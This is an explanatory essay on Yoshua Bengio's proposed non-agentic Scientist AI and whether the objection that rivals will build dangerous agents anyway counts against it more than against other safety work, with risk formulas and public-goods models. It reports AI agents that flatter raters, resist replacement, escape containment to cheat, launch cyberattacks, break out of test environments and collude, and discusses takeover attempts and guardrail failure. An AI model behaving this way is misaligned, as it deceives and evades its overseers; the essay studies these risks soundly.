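# Does "Others Will Build It Anyway" Count Against Scientist AI Alone or Against All AI Safety Work?

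## What Scientist AI is and what the objection says

Scientist AI is a proposed kind of artificial intelligence that would predict and explain without pursuing goals. A user would give it a statement, and it would return the probability that the statement is true. Yoshua Bengio, a University of Montreal computer scientist whose research on neural networks helped make today's AI possible, set out the proposal with twelve co-authors in February 2025. In June 2025 he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to build it.

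A common objection to Scientist AI is that it would change little even if it worked, because other developers will keep building dangerous AI. People could make the same objection to almost any precaution that one group takes alone. Whether it is especially strong against Scientist AI depends on what the design is and what its designers want it for.

### Agents and why companies build them

An agent is an AI system that plans and acts in the world to reach goals. Agency comes in degrees. A chatbot that explains how to book a flight is barely an agent, while a system that searches the airlines, pays with the user's card and rebooks when the airline cancels is clearly one. LawZero breaks agency into affordances (the means a system has of affecting the world), goal-directedness and intelligence. Scientist AI is an attempt to raise intelligence as far as possible while keeping the other two low.

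Companies build agents because agents can do jobs. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that many human tasks require acting as well as knowing. It adds that AI researchers have for decades modeled their work on the human mind, which combines intelligence and agency. By early 2025 the leading companies were working on agents for nearly every task a human can do.

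The worry about agents starts with how companies train them. In his September 2026 blog post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio describes two stages. In pretraining, a network learns to imitate text written by people with goals of their own. In reinforcement learning, developers adjust the network by trial and error to make behaviour that scored well more likely. They reward correct answers to checkable problems, completed tasks in the outside world, and responses approved by human raters or by AI models standing in for them.

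Bengio thinks both stages can leave a system with goals that nobody wrote down. Raters respond well to flattery, so training on their approval rewards it. Staying in operation is useful for almost any task, so a system that is good at finding ways to finish tasks may start to resist replacement. Bengio notes that words like "seek" and "try" are shorthand for what training produces and don't imply consciousness. The post followed a run of incidents in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and launched cyberattacks. Bengio rightly presents the account as a set of hypotheses about those incidents.

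### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The central component of Scientist AI is a neural network called the Predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the input is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output is 0.05. Ordinary language models instead compute the probability of the next word. If a million web pages repeat a false claim, a good next-word model should predict that claim as a likely continuation, but the Predictor should still give it a low probability of being true.

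*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) denotes the Predictor's output by $Q(y \mid x)$, the estimated probability of statement $y$ in context $x$. The network only approximates its target, a Bayesian posterior, which is the result of updating prior probabilities on a body of data according to probability theory. For harder questions, another component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof sketch, and the system averages the Predictor's estimates over them.

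Two requirements are supposed to keep goals out of the Predictor. The first is that, before training, a process called contextualization sorts all the data into facts and communication acts. Measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven mathematics count as facts. Nearly everything else is recorded as a communication act, meaning that a certain person said a certain thing at a certain time, and the Predictor has to infer from the other evidence whether it was true. A passage in which someone pleads for their life is then evidence about that person, whereas a next-word model would learn to continue the passage.

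The other requirement, consequence-invariance, is that no training signal may depend on the effects of the Predictor's answers on the world. LawZero explains the danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil, forecasts that Brazil will lose, and then deliberately loses the game. The forecast is accurate because the player made it come true. Training that scores the Predictor only against a fixed dataset never rewards this. The requirement also applies to developers, who may not choose the next Predictor based on how the last one's answers turned out.

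None of this stops the Predictor from forecasting consequences when someone asks about them, including the consequences of its own answers. The designers use that ability to build a guardrail, meaning a separate system that checks an AI's proposed action or answer and blocks it if the estimated risk is too high. Before releasing an answer, ordinary program code around the Predictor (the "scaffold") asks for the probability of some specified harm $H$ if the answer goes out, and for the probability of the same harm if it does not. It withholds the answer when

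$$\log\frac{P(H \mid \text{release})}{1-P(H \mid \text{release})} \;-\; \log\frac{P(H \mid \text{withhold})}{1-P(H \mid \text{withhold})} \;>\; \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is a threshold that people set in advance. In LawZero's example a user asks whether a certain procedure would yield five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%, and then puts the chance that releasing this number leads to harm at 30%. Suppose the chance of harm without an answer were 1%. Releasing the number would then raise the odds from 1 to 99 to 3 to 7, about forty-two-fold, and the user would get a "no prediction" symbol.

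### Why the designers expect it to be safe

The Predictor vets its own answers, so if training accidentally gave it hidden goals, the vetting would be as compromised as the answers. Bengio and colleagues devote most of their 2026 paper to trying to show that this outcome is improbable.

They call a Predictor dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail would still raise the risk of a specified harm above a set threshold. A single wrong estimate would rarely be enough. The Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many queries, so that the guardrail kept letting through what it should block. There are enormously many ways to answer all possible queries, and only a tiny share of them contain such coordinated errors. A network picked at random before training is therefore very unlikely to be dangerous.

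Training does not pick networks at random. Reinforcement learning on real-world results could steer a network towards the rare dangerous patterns, because those patterns might bring about results that score well. Consequence-invariance removes that signal, so only accidental correlations could push training that way. The paper turns this reasoning into a theorem: given assumptions about how training behaves and about how rare dangerous Predictors are at each level of training error, the probability of ending up with one is small. In their earlier paper, Bengio and colleagues also hoped that the system would become safer as it grew, because the training objective has a single best solution and more computing power should bring the Predictor closer to it. They cite evidence that current models instead become more prone to deception as they grow.

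The theorem depends on its assumptions. The paper argues that dangerous Predictors are rare, then uses that claim as an assumption in the proof. It lists requirements for contextualization but gives no algorithm that meets them, and LawZero itself says that the assumptions would benefit from empirical stress-testing. The theorem also covers only hidden goals in the Predictor. It does not cover errors caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse by people, or agents that other companies train in the usual way, which are the systems that people who raise the objection have in mind.

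### An alternative to agents and a guardrail on agents

The 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues names three uses for Scientist AI:

- a tool that helps human scientists work faster, in medicine for example, by proposing explanations and designing experiments;
- a guardrail that double-checks the actions agents propose and blocks the harmful ones;
- a research tool for building even more capable AI safely, a job the paper considers particularly dangerous to give to agents.

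Discussions of the proposal easily blur two roles that are quite different. As an alternative to agents, Scientist AI would supply much of what people want from advanced AI, so that society could build fewer powerful agents or none. It competes with agents, and it succeeds to the extent that people use it in their place. As a guardrail on agents, it takes for granted that companies build and sell them. It then succeeds to the extent that those companies install it, and it might well make agents easier to sell, since the paper speaks of "enabling their safe deployment". An agent with a guardrail is still an agent. (The designers also allow for an agentic version of Scientist AI itself, with the goal-seeking part in readable code around the Predictor.)

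The paper proposes Scientist AI both as an alternative to general-purpose agents and as a guardrail on them. It mainly recommends that society turn away from the race to build such agents. But it also recommends the guardrail as pragmatic risk management if society goes ahead, and its abstract offers protection against agents "that might be created despite the risks involved". If a critic showed that companies will never give up agents, that would be a serious objection to the alternative but not much of one to the guardrail.

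### LawZero's money and progress

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, a 2026 open letter in the newsletter Transformer, Bengio recalls long treating catastrophic risk as a remote problem that other people would fix in time, until ChatGPT appeared. LawZero grew out of Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio also founded. LawZero started with about US$30 million from donors, and a Gates Foundation grant helped bring the total above US$35 million, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*.

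Much larger support arrived in 2026. In July LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and testing core components of Scientist AI. On 16 September Canada and Germany announced joint funding of C$300 million (more than US$200 million). News reports such as AFP's *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) gave that figure without qualification, while LawZero (2026) called it a commitment of "up to" that amount. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reported that the money will pay for a Berlin office and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada. LawZero has said that it chose a non-profit structure to insulate itself from market and government pressures. It looks insulated from market pressure, but its independence from governments is harder to judge now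 that two of them are its largest backers.

Outsiders cannot yet examine a working Scientist AI. In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed papers but no released system. One paper tested existing language models of 8 to 32 billion parameters and found that they could often detect where researchers had disturbed their internal activity. This bears on whether a model could notice that it is in training, but it does not test the Predictor. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an admiring book excerpt from November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and Scientist AI will first serve as a guardrail that monitors agents such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. That role depends on other companies' cooperation.

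### The objection

Most other safety work keeps the agent and tries to make it behave safely. Alignment researchers try to make an AI's goals and behaviour match what its developers and users intend, whereas Bengio wants a system with no goals. Interpretability is a set of methods for finding out what an AI is computing internally, such as looking for activity that accompanies deception. Companies also take precautions with their own models, such as testing them before release, limiting who may use a risky capability or delaying a launch, and some write these precautions into published safety frameworks.

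The everyday version of the objection to Scientist AI is roughly that even if LawZero succeeds in building a powerful AI that is honest and has no goals, the big companies and their foreign rivals will still build agents, because agents are what customers and armies will pay for. On this view, the danger was always going to come from those agents, and one harmless system doesn't make them harmless, so the effort is wasted.

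Bengio and colleagues would accept much of this objection but disagree about what follows from it. In their 2025 paper, they say that competitive pressure will make developers less cautious, which raises the risk of losing control, and that some people may release dangerous systems on purpose.

The objection that "others will build it anyway" applies to other safety work in nearly the same way as to Scientist AI. A company that had aligned its own agent perfectly, or could read every computation inside it, would still have competitors who had done neither. At first sight the objection fits Scientist AI better, because a developer who adopts it as an alternative to agents gives up the ability to act, which is much of what makes agents valuable, while a developer who aligns an agent still has an agent to sell. But unless something about building an AI without goals makes the objection stronger,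 it counts just as much against every precaution that a developer takes alone.

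## Four claims that the objection can make

"Others will build it anyway" is a forecast about other developers. It is an argument against a safety measure only when combined with a premise about what the forecast means for that measure. People add different premises, often without stating them, so the objection can be any of at least four arguments. These arguments need different evidence, and answering one may not answer the others.

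### Residual risk

The simplest version concerns the systems that a safety measure doesn't reach.

1. Several developers can build dangerous agents, and some of them will.
2. A safety measure that one developer applies to its own system does not change anyone else's system.
3. Therefore the other developers' systems stay as dangerous as before.

This claim holds only if rivals have the chips, staff and knowledge to build dangerous agents, and will carry on whatever the careful developer does. In September 2021, Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed in writing how long a leader might have before such rivals appear. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about advanced AI for more than twenty years, guessed that in the best case a few actors would have no such rivals for three months to two years.

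The residual-risk claim would be false if one developer were so far ahead that nobody else could build a dangerous system, if the rivals' agents turned out to be safe already, or if rivals changed their systems in response to what the careful developer did. The claim depends on whether the safety measure reaches systems that other people run, not on how the safe system works inside. If LawZero persuaded Anthropic and Google to install its guardrail, it would change their agents, and the second premise would no longer hold.

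### Displacement

The displacement claim is a more serious charge, because it makes restraint harmful and not just insufficient.

1. A developer that holds back, or accepts a cost for safety, loses customers, staff, money or influence.
2. Rivals gain what it loses.
3. Those rivals are less careful.
4. Therefore restraint hands ground to less careful developers.

Rob Wiblin raised a version of this claim when he interviewed Bengio for the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026. He paraphrased Anthropic's view as being that its work probably ought to be illegal, but that it has to do the work because others would do it even more dangerously. Bengio agreed that companies reason this way and called their behaviour "locally rational", since a company that put safety first and withheld a dangerous model would drop out of the race and stop mattering.

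The premise that rivals are less careful needs evidence, and every company has an interest in believing it about the others. The claim fails if the rivals are too far behind to take the business, or if customers would rather wait than switch. It also depends on the alignment tax, which is the capability, money or time a developer gives up by choosing the safer method. If a precaution requires no such sacrifice, taking it gives rivals no advantage.

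LawZero has never sold an agent, so it has little market share to lose to other developers. The argument applies more strongly to Bengio's open letter urging safety-minded staff to leave frontier companies than to Scientist AI, because their replacements may care less about safety.

### Adoption

Someone who grants that the safe method works can still doubt that anyone else will use it.

1. The safer method costs a rival something.
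2. A rival will take it up only if the benefits to that rival outweigh the cost, or if somebody forces it to.
3. For this method the cost is too high, and nobody will force it.
4. Therefore rivals will not take up the method.

Bengio told Wiblin that companies don't currently know how to stay competitive while having strong safety guarantees, and that most of them would use a technique that offered both. Wiblin added, "Depending on the cost," and Bengio accepted the correction. So they disagree with the sceptic mainly about how high that cost would be.

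Bengio expects training a Scientist AI to cost about as much as training a current model, because only the training objective and data preparation differ. Wiblin estimated that using it as a guardrail would roughly double the computing needed, since the company would have to run a second model as capable as the agent. Bengio called that roughly right, though he had said earlier in the interview that a guardrail could need less because it specialises in predicting harm.

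Trying an unproven method is also risky. In Wiblin's example, a leading company that moved 20% of its staff onto Scientist AI would fall behind its main competitor if the method failed. Bengio thinks that attention is scarcer than money in these companies. A rival asked to replace its agents altogether would also lose its product. In his introduction to the interview, Wiblin said that the world's demand for agents had been the biggest practical objection to the proposal until recently.

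LawZero plans an experiment that bears directly on this. It would use its own method to train small models, under about 10 billion parameters, from scratch, then compare their capability and honesty with those of ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It would also fine-tune larger existing models (train them further on its own objective) and track whether deception falls as training continues. Lost capability will be hard to measure in the fine-tuned models. LawZero has found that most openly available models score worse on standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning of any kind, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to those benchmarks. A rival paying to use the method would be better evidence against the adoption claim.

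### Defence

The defence claim is about what the safe system can do once somebody else's dangerous system exists, or is about to.

1. Someone will build a system that escapes control or attacks.
2. Stopping that system, or preventing anyone from building it, takes certain powers.
3. The safe system lacks those powers.
4. Therefore the safe system cannot protect anyone from it.

Yudkowsky (2022) made the best-known statement of this kind in *AGI ruin*, a list of 43 reasons to expect that AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can) will be lethal. He writes that people can't just build a system that is safe because it is very weak and "declare victory", since more actors will later be able to build a stronger one and one of them will do so. A sponge is harmless too, he adds, but it would not stop Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months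 later. He expects five more actors to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first.

Yudkowsky concludes that the first builders must use their AI for a "pivotal act", an action drastic enough to prevent anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His usual example is destroying all GPUs, the chips that train AI. He doesn't recommend this and uses it only to show how much power such an act would take. He thinks no weak system could do anything comparable.

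Zvi Mowshowitz's *On AGI Ruin* splits Yudkowsky's version of the argument into premises that a reader can accept or reject one at a time. Two of them are that AGI will arrive mostly on schedule, safe or not, unless a pivotal act stops it, and that every known pivotal act needs a powerful AGI. So even in this version, the forecast about rivals is separate from the doubt about defence. Someone could accept that AGI is coming and still think that export controls, treaties or better security might contain it.

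Yudkowsky's statement is about weak systems, but Scientist AI's designers want it to be very intelligent. In the 2021 conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether a system can be both very capable and free of goals. Ngo suggested that developers might build AIs that understand the world much better than people do while being much less agentic, such as an AI that only proves theorems. Yudkowsky replied that if such a theorem-prover made a pivotal act possible, that research would "immediately trump everything else". But he doubted that capability and agency could be separated so easily. He compared the problem to training a system to drive red cars, which also makes it good at driving blue ones.

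He therefore has two reasons to doubt a proposal like Scientist AI. The first is about the design itself, since a very capable predictor might not stay free of goals. The second is that even a predictor that did stay free of goals would have to help its builders stop everyone else. The same is true of an aligned agent, which does nothing to stop a laboratory that catches up six months later if its owner only rents it out to write software.

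A stronger system might not be enough either. Byrnes (2022) argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that even powerful, well-behaved AGIs would fail to protect people in many scenarios. Attack may be easier than defence, people may not trust the good AGIs enough to let them act, and the defenders may lack resources. Byrnes suspects that only extreme measures would work, such as forcibly preventing anyone from creating AGIs. If that is right, the defence claim counts against nearly all safety work, whether or not the safe system has goals.

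The defence claim is weaker if the first dangerous systems are not very powerful. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* gives reasons to expect this. An AI may attempt a takeover with a small chance of success because it expects its developer to replace it within months, or because it overestimates itself. Good forecasts and well-patched computers might be enough to defend against such attackers. If ordinary defences stopped a series of attempted takeovers, that would be evidence against the defence claim, at least for attackers of that strength.

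Bengio and colleagues concede part of the point. They write that regulations and treaties can reduce the risk from hostile actors and rogue systems but cannot remove it, and that a safe superintelligent agent may be necessary to defend humanity. Using Scientist AI as a research tool would be a step towards such an agent, but it leaves open who protects people in the meantime.

### "Useless", "not enough" and "we should build it first"

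People who accept some of these claims draw quite different conclusions from them.

The claim that a safety measure is not enough follows easily from the residual-risk claim and a judgement that the remaining danger is too high. Bengio accepts this about his own proposal. According to Fortune (2026), he doesn't think a technical solution is sufficient alone, and he told 80,000 Hours that somebody who wants AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail. He also wants international agreements to manage the risks and to keep any single party from controlling the most powerful AI.

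To show that the measure is useless, a critic has to establish three things. The first is that the measure has no useful effect on rivals, which requires the adoption claim and also that the measure doesn't influence them through law or public opinion. The second is that the system is no use for defence. The third is that making the developer's own system safe doesn't matter, which is hard to show. It is true if one uncontrolled AI is enough to kill everyone and somebody is certain to build one, because a safe system then changes at most whose AI kills everyone and when. Yudkowsky comes close to holding both of those views. If another catastrophe is only likely, removing one source of danger lowers the total risk, by an amount that depends on how many other sources there are and how dangerous each one is.

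"Not enough" doesn't imply "useless", because a goal can need several things at once. If avoiding disaster takes both a safe way of building AI and a treaty that makes everyone use it, neither is enough without the other, and the world can't do without either. (If the treaty were impossible, the safe method would lose much of its value, so the critic can still win by showing that.)

A measure also doesn't have to eliminate the danger to be worth having. Wiblin described the thinking of many people in technical AI safety with a hypothetical case in which fixing the worst faults in current practice cuts the chance of disaster from 50% to 10%. He called 10% a preposterous risk to run, but the fixes would still have removed four-fifths of the danger.

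The conclusion "We should build it first" depends on the displacement claim and also assumes that the speaker's system would be safer than its rivals' and that being first brings a lasting advantage. A developer who arrives first but cannot do anything about the next five developers has gained only a few months. So the conclusion usually requires either that the defence claim be false of the speaker's own system or that the speaker have some other way to turn a lead into influence over the other developers.

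A company is in an awkward position if it uses "others will build it anyway" both to dismiss Scientist AI and to justify its own agents. If rivals' systems make a safe predictor pointless, they also make a safe agent pointless, unless the agent can do something about the rivals that the predictor can't.

### A perfect method with one user

A thought experiment helps show which claims depend on agency. Suppose a developer finds a perfect safety method that nobody else uses. In one case, the method produces a non-agentic system like Scientist AI. In the other, it produces an aligned agent exactly as capable as the best rival's agent, at no extra cost.

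| Claim | Non-agentic system | Aligned agent equal to the best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Residual risk | Rivals' agents stay as dangerous as before | Rivals' agents stay as dangerous as before |
| Displacement | Customers who want agents go to rivals | Customers have no reason to leave |
| Adoption | Rivals would have to give up their agents | Rivals could keep selling agents |
| Defence | People must act on what the system tells them | The system can act itself, though it may still lose |

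Residual risk is the same in both cases because the rivals' systems are unchanged. In a 2024 post, *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd goes further and supposes that the developers of the first AGIs succeed in making them follow orders. He expects that as more people own such systems, they will face a one-off prisoner's dilemma with a growing number of players, in which whoever attacks first probably wins. The nuclear standoff is similar and has held so far, but it has only nine participants. The remaining danger in Herd's scenario comes from the owners, so perfect alignment to their orders doesn't reduce it.

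The adoption claim changes a great deal when the safe system can act. If the only perfect safety method produces a system that can't act, rivals' wish to sell agents is enough to explain why none of them use it. That doesn't explain why they would reject a method for building an aligned agent that is just as good and costs no more. They must be unable to get the method, doubt that it works, be too busy to switch, or want a system without such limits. Publishing the method and demonstrating it convincingly would remove most of these obstacles, but wouldn't stop people who want a dangerous system. The displacement claim also changes, because it too depends on what the developer gives up, though the difference would be small for a developer with no customers to lose.

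The aligned agent has an advantage in defence, but perhaps a smaller one than it first seems. A predictor could estimate which attacks are likely, explain how a weapon works and check whether a countermeasure would do harm, but people would have to carry out the response. That delay could be fatal in a cyberattack that lasts minutes, though it matters much less when preparing for a threat that takes months to develop. The aligned agent can respond at once, but it is only as capable as the best of several rivals, and if Byrnes is right about attack and defence, an equally capable defender may well lose.

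Bengio hopes to develop an agentic version of Scientist AI. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said it would choose actions by estimating how likely they are to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. Developers would train the part that proposes actions together with the part that checks them, so that the proposer doesn't learn to exploit the checker's mistakes. If this worked at a competitive price, there would be little reason to raise the objection against Scientist AI in particular. But it would need about as much computing power as the leading models, which Bengio says LawZero can't pay for alone, and he expects it to take years rather than months.

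### Whether others will is not settled

All four arguments treat the rivals' behaviour as given. But "others will" is a prediction about decisions that people have not yet made, and its probability depends partly on what they believe. Herd points out that if a disaster seems likely and that opinion spreads, people will work harder to avoid it, which makes it less likely. Belief can also make the predicted outcome more likely. A developer who is sure that rivals will go ahead has a reason to go ahead too, and the rivals can see this and reason the same way. The forecast then comes true partly because developers act on it, as in LawZero's footballer example.

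Safety research might change the odds by making governments more willing to regulate AI. Bengio and colleagues think that only global coordination can end the race, and they hope that a safe way to get many of AI's benefits would make it easier for countries to agree on rules. Bengio told Wiblin that governments avoid regulating because they fear that safety requirements would give other countries an advantage, and that a competent, demonstrably safe AI would weaken this fear. Laws could then apply to companies that would never have adopted the method by choice. This is plausible but untested, since no government has yet had such a system to point to. The argument doesn't require the system to lack goals, so a breakthrough in alignment could work equally well.

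Yudkowsky argues in his list that as chips spread and methods improve, weaker and weaker actors become able to build dangerous AI. Even if every powerful actor held back together, he says, they would only postpone the problem unless progress in both hardware and software stopped everywhere. Changing the plans of a few leading companies is therefore a much smaller task than changing the forecast permanently. Postponement still has some value if people can use the time. Bengio wants companies to install the early guardrail partly because it would reduce some of the risk now, which would give researchers longer to finish the agentic version.

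## How much total risk falls when one developer becomes safe

A simple formula shows how far one developer's safety lowers the total risk. Suppose that developer $i$ has a probability $p_i$ of causing a catastrophe, and that one developer's failure makes another's neither more nor less likely. The world avoids catastrophe only if every developer avoids it, so the total risk is

$$R = 1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n).$$

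If five developers each have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that all five avoid causing one is $0.95^5$, or 77.4%, so the total risk is 22.6%. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

| Case | The careful developer | Each of the other four | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes | 5% | 5% | 22.6% |
| One adopts a perfect method | 0% | 5% | 18.5% |
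| One adopts a good method | 1% | 5% | 19.4% |
| All five halve their risk | 2.5% | 2.5% | 11.9% |
| One is perfect, rivals get worse | 0% | 6.5% | 23.6% |
| One is perfect, rivals improve | 0% | 4% | 15.1% |

If only one developer adopts a perfect safety method, total risk falls by about four percentage points. It doesn't fall by the full five because another developer would sometimes have caused a catastrophe as well. In general, the reduction is the developer's own risk, $p_i$, multiplied by the chance that all the others avoid catastrophe, which here is 0.05 × 0.815.

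The sceptic is right when that product is small. If each of the other four had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that all four would avoid it would be only one in sixteen, and making one developer perfectly safe would lower the total risk from 94.1% to 93.8%. Anyone who thinks a safe developer makes almost no difference has to believe the others are about that dangerous.

Whether one developer uses a perfect method or a good one matters less than what the other four do. Cutting that developer's risk from 1% to zero lowers total risk by less than one percentage point, while halving the risk at all five lowers it by almost eleven. A guardrail that stopped half of all catastrophes would therefore reduce total risk over twice as much at five developers as a flawless system would at one. A guardrail that stopped only a fifth of them would match the flawless system if all five developers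 used it.

*You Can Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2002) applies the same arithmetic to two neighbouring countries with one nuclear reactor each, where a meltdown in either would ruin both. If each reactor has a 10% chance of meltdown and the loss to each country would be 1,000, each country's expected loss is 190 when neither installs safeguards. Making its own reactor safe saves a country 100 if the neighbour's is already safe, but 90 if it isn't, so the neighbour's unsafe reactor reduces the benefit of safeguards by a tenth. If safeguards cost 95, each country will pay for them only if it expects the other to do so. Heal and Kunreuther found a much larger effect in a computer network with many unprotected machines, where the incentive to protect one more falls almost to zero.

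### The break-even point for displacement

Displacement would make the other four more dangerous. If they rise to 6.5% each, the total is 23.6%, which is higher than if no developer had become safe. The break-even level $q$ solves $(1-q)^4 = 0.95^5$, which gives about 6.2%. In this example, restraint raises total risk only if it makes each rival more dangerous by roughly a quarter or more.

Whether that is likely depends on how a developer's risk changes with its market share. Suppose, crudely, that the two are proportional. If the careful developer loses all its customers and the rivals divide them equally, each rival's risk rises by a quarter, to 6.25%, and the total is 22.8%, almost exactly where it began. If only half the customers leave, the total falls to 20.7%. So losing customers to equally careful rivals is not enough to make restraint harmful. The rivals must be less careful than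 the developer that held back, or its restraint must make them more dangerous in some other way.

Pollution policy has a similar problem. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett describes "trade leakage", in which some countries cut their emissions, their industries' costs rise, production moves abroad, and other countries emit more. The usual worry is that leakage cancels part of the cut. The displacement claim is stronger because it requires leakage of more than 100%.

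Rivals might also improve, for example by copying the method. If the risk from each of the other four falls to 4%, the total risk is 15.1%, and the benefit of the first developer's change nearly doubles.

### Who becomes safe matters more than how

The total is 18.5% whether the developer reached zero by replacing its agents with a predictor that has no goals, aligning its agents perfectly, using interpretability to catch every dangerous plan, or closing down. The design can matter only by changing the other developers' probabilities, either because rivals react to it or because the safe system helps defend against their systems.

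How much the total risk falls depends on whether the safe developer was dangerous before. LawZero has never released a powerful agent, so it isn't one of the five. Adding it as a sixth developer with zero risk leaves the total at 22.6%, as would adding a new company that launched a perfectly aligned agent. Either newcomer can reduce the risk only by changing what the five do or by helping to defend against them, whereas an existing company that makes its own agents safe directly lowers the total by the four points. This makes the objection look stronger against LawZero than against precautions at Anthropic or Google, but the reason is that LawZero is a newcomer, not that its AI lacks agency.

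### Sums, weakest links and best shots

Safety from catastrophe is what economists call a public good: everyone benefits from it, including people who did nothing to provide it, and one person's benefit leaves no less for others. Economists had traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what everyone contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, added two other rules. If $x_i$ is the contribution of person $i$ and $X$ the amount that everyone gets, the three rules are

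$$X = \sum_i x_i, \qquad X = \min_i x_i, \qquad X = \max_i x_i.$$

The weakest-link rule (the minimum) counts only the smallest contribution, while the best-shot rule (the maximum) counts only the largest. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates these rules with a city's defences. A wall's strength may depend on its builders' total work or on its height at the lowest point. If the city has several walls, perhaps only the highest matters. Barrett applied the rules to relations between countries. Cutting greenhouse gases depends on the sum of all countries' efforts, eradicating a disease depends on the weakest link, and discovering a vaccine needs only one country to succeed.

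AI accidents are often classed as a weakest-link problem. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) classes them this way because unsafe development anywhere could put everyone at risk. Harm could spread that far, but that doesn't mean only the worst developer matters. Under a strict weakest-link rule, making one of five equally dangerous developers safe would achieve nothing, but by the formula it lowers the total risk by about four percentage points. When the individual risks are small, the total is close to their sum (25% in the example, compared with the true 22.6%), so each developer made safe reduces it. Disease eradication is different, because a disease that survives in one country can spread back to all the others and undo their work. The weakest-link rule describes AI risk well only when one developer is far more dangerous than the rest.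 If one developer is certain to cause a catastrophe, the total risk is 100% whatever the others do.

Defences can depend on the best effort, the weakest or both. Yudkowsky's pivotal act is a pure best shot, since one sufficiently powerful actor would protect everyone and the second most powerful would add nothing. Barrett counts defence against bioterrorism as a weakest-link good, because a pathogen released in one country threatens all of them. He therefore expects countries to spend less on prevention and more on limiting the damage, for example by stockpiling vaccines. Software security depends on both, because only one team has to find a flaw and write the patch, but every hospital and power company has to install it. A predictor without goals could help a great deal with finding flaws, but neither it nor an aligned agent could make everyone install the patches.

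Research results fit the best-shot rule well. Scientists in the United States developed the polio vaccines, and health workers now use them all over the world. Blomquist and colleagues give formal verification and robustness methods as possible AI examples, and they expect advances in interpretability to influence the whole field even if companies restrict them at first. A published method from one laboratory in Montreal could lower the risk at all five developers, so the residual-risk claim is a weak objection to research that others can use. Each developer would still have to use the method, just as eradicating polio requires every country to vaccinate. Blomquist and colleagues also warn that better interpretability might help developers build more capable and riskier systems.

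Hirshleifer's analysis also predicts that underprovision will be mildest under the weakest-link rule, where anyone who slacks reduces their own protection too, and worst under the best-shot rule, where everyone has a reason to wait for someone else to do the work. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found the same pattern in experiments. Companies are therefore especially likely to leave shareable safety research, a best-shot good, to others, which is a good reason for governments and donors to fund it.

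### Testing the model's assumptions

The formula assumes that developers fail independently, which events in 2026 give reason to doubt. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had all compromised outside organisations during cybersecurity tests with the same contractor, Irregular. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* acknowledges that some of its test environments unintentionally gave models internet access. Anthropic found three such incidents when it reviewed 141,006 test runs. None of them was a catastrophe, but one contractor's mistake exposed three competitors at once, and shared components could have the same effect.

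Making one developer safe lowers total risk less when developers' failures share a cause. Suppose there is a 3% chance that a common flaw makes every ordinary system fail, and that each developer has a further, independent 2% chance of failing. Each still has a risk of about 5%, but the total is now 12.3%, because many of the failures would happen together. Making one developer perfectly safe lowers the total only to 10.5%. Removing only the common flaw lowers it to 9.6%.

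Systems that are safe individually might also do harm together. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of research on AI safety and AI ethics, lists collusion and coordination failures between AI systems among the reasons individual safety doesn't guarantee collective safety. It found only six papers on this theme across the two fields. The formula leaves out such harms because it gives a total risk of zero when every developer's risk is zero.

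The number of developers won't stay fixed either. If a new developer with a 5% risk enters after one of the five becomes safe, the total returns to 22.6%. With ten developers at 5% each, the total is 40.1%, and making one of them safe lowers it to 37.0%. Adding developers raises the risk even if they all mean well. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes the "unilateralist's curse", in which the more people who can each take a risky step on their own judgement, the more likely it is that one of them wrongly thinks it safe. For now, Blomquist and colleagues describe AI development as highly concentrated, so assuming a small, fixed number of developers is more accurate today than it would be in the future Yudkowsky describes, where weaker and weaker actors can build dangerous systems.

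Developers also differ in how dangerous they are. If one has a 15% risk and the other four have 2% each, the total risk is 21.6%. Making the dangerous one safe lowers it to 7.8%, but making one of the others safe lowers it only to 20.0%. We should therefore expect less from voluntary caution, because the developers most willing to adopt a safer method are probably not the most dangerous ones.

Finally, the formula assumes that catastrophe happens at most once. That suits extinction, but the world could survive some catastrophes and then suffer more. Heal and Kunreuther contrast the reactors with acid rain, where each country's damage adds to the others', so one country's cleanup is worth the same whatever its neighbours do. If AI catastrophes added up in this way, one developer's perfect safety would cut the expected number of catastrophes from 0.25 to 0.20 however dangerous its rivals were,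 and "others will build it anyway" would be no reason to value that safety less.

The result is different if the 5% risk recurs every year. The chance of a catastrophe within ten years would then be 92% with five dangerous developers and 87% with four, so making one developer safe would hardly change the eventual outcome. But it would increase the average time until a catastrophe from about 4.4 years to 5.4.

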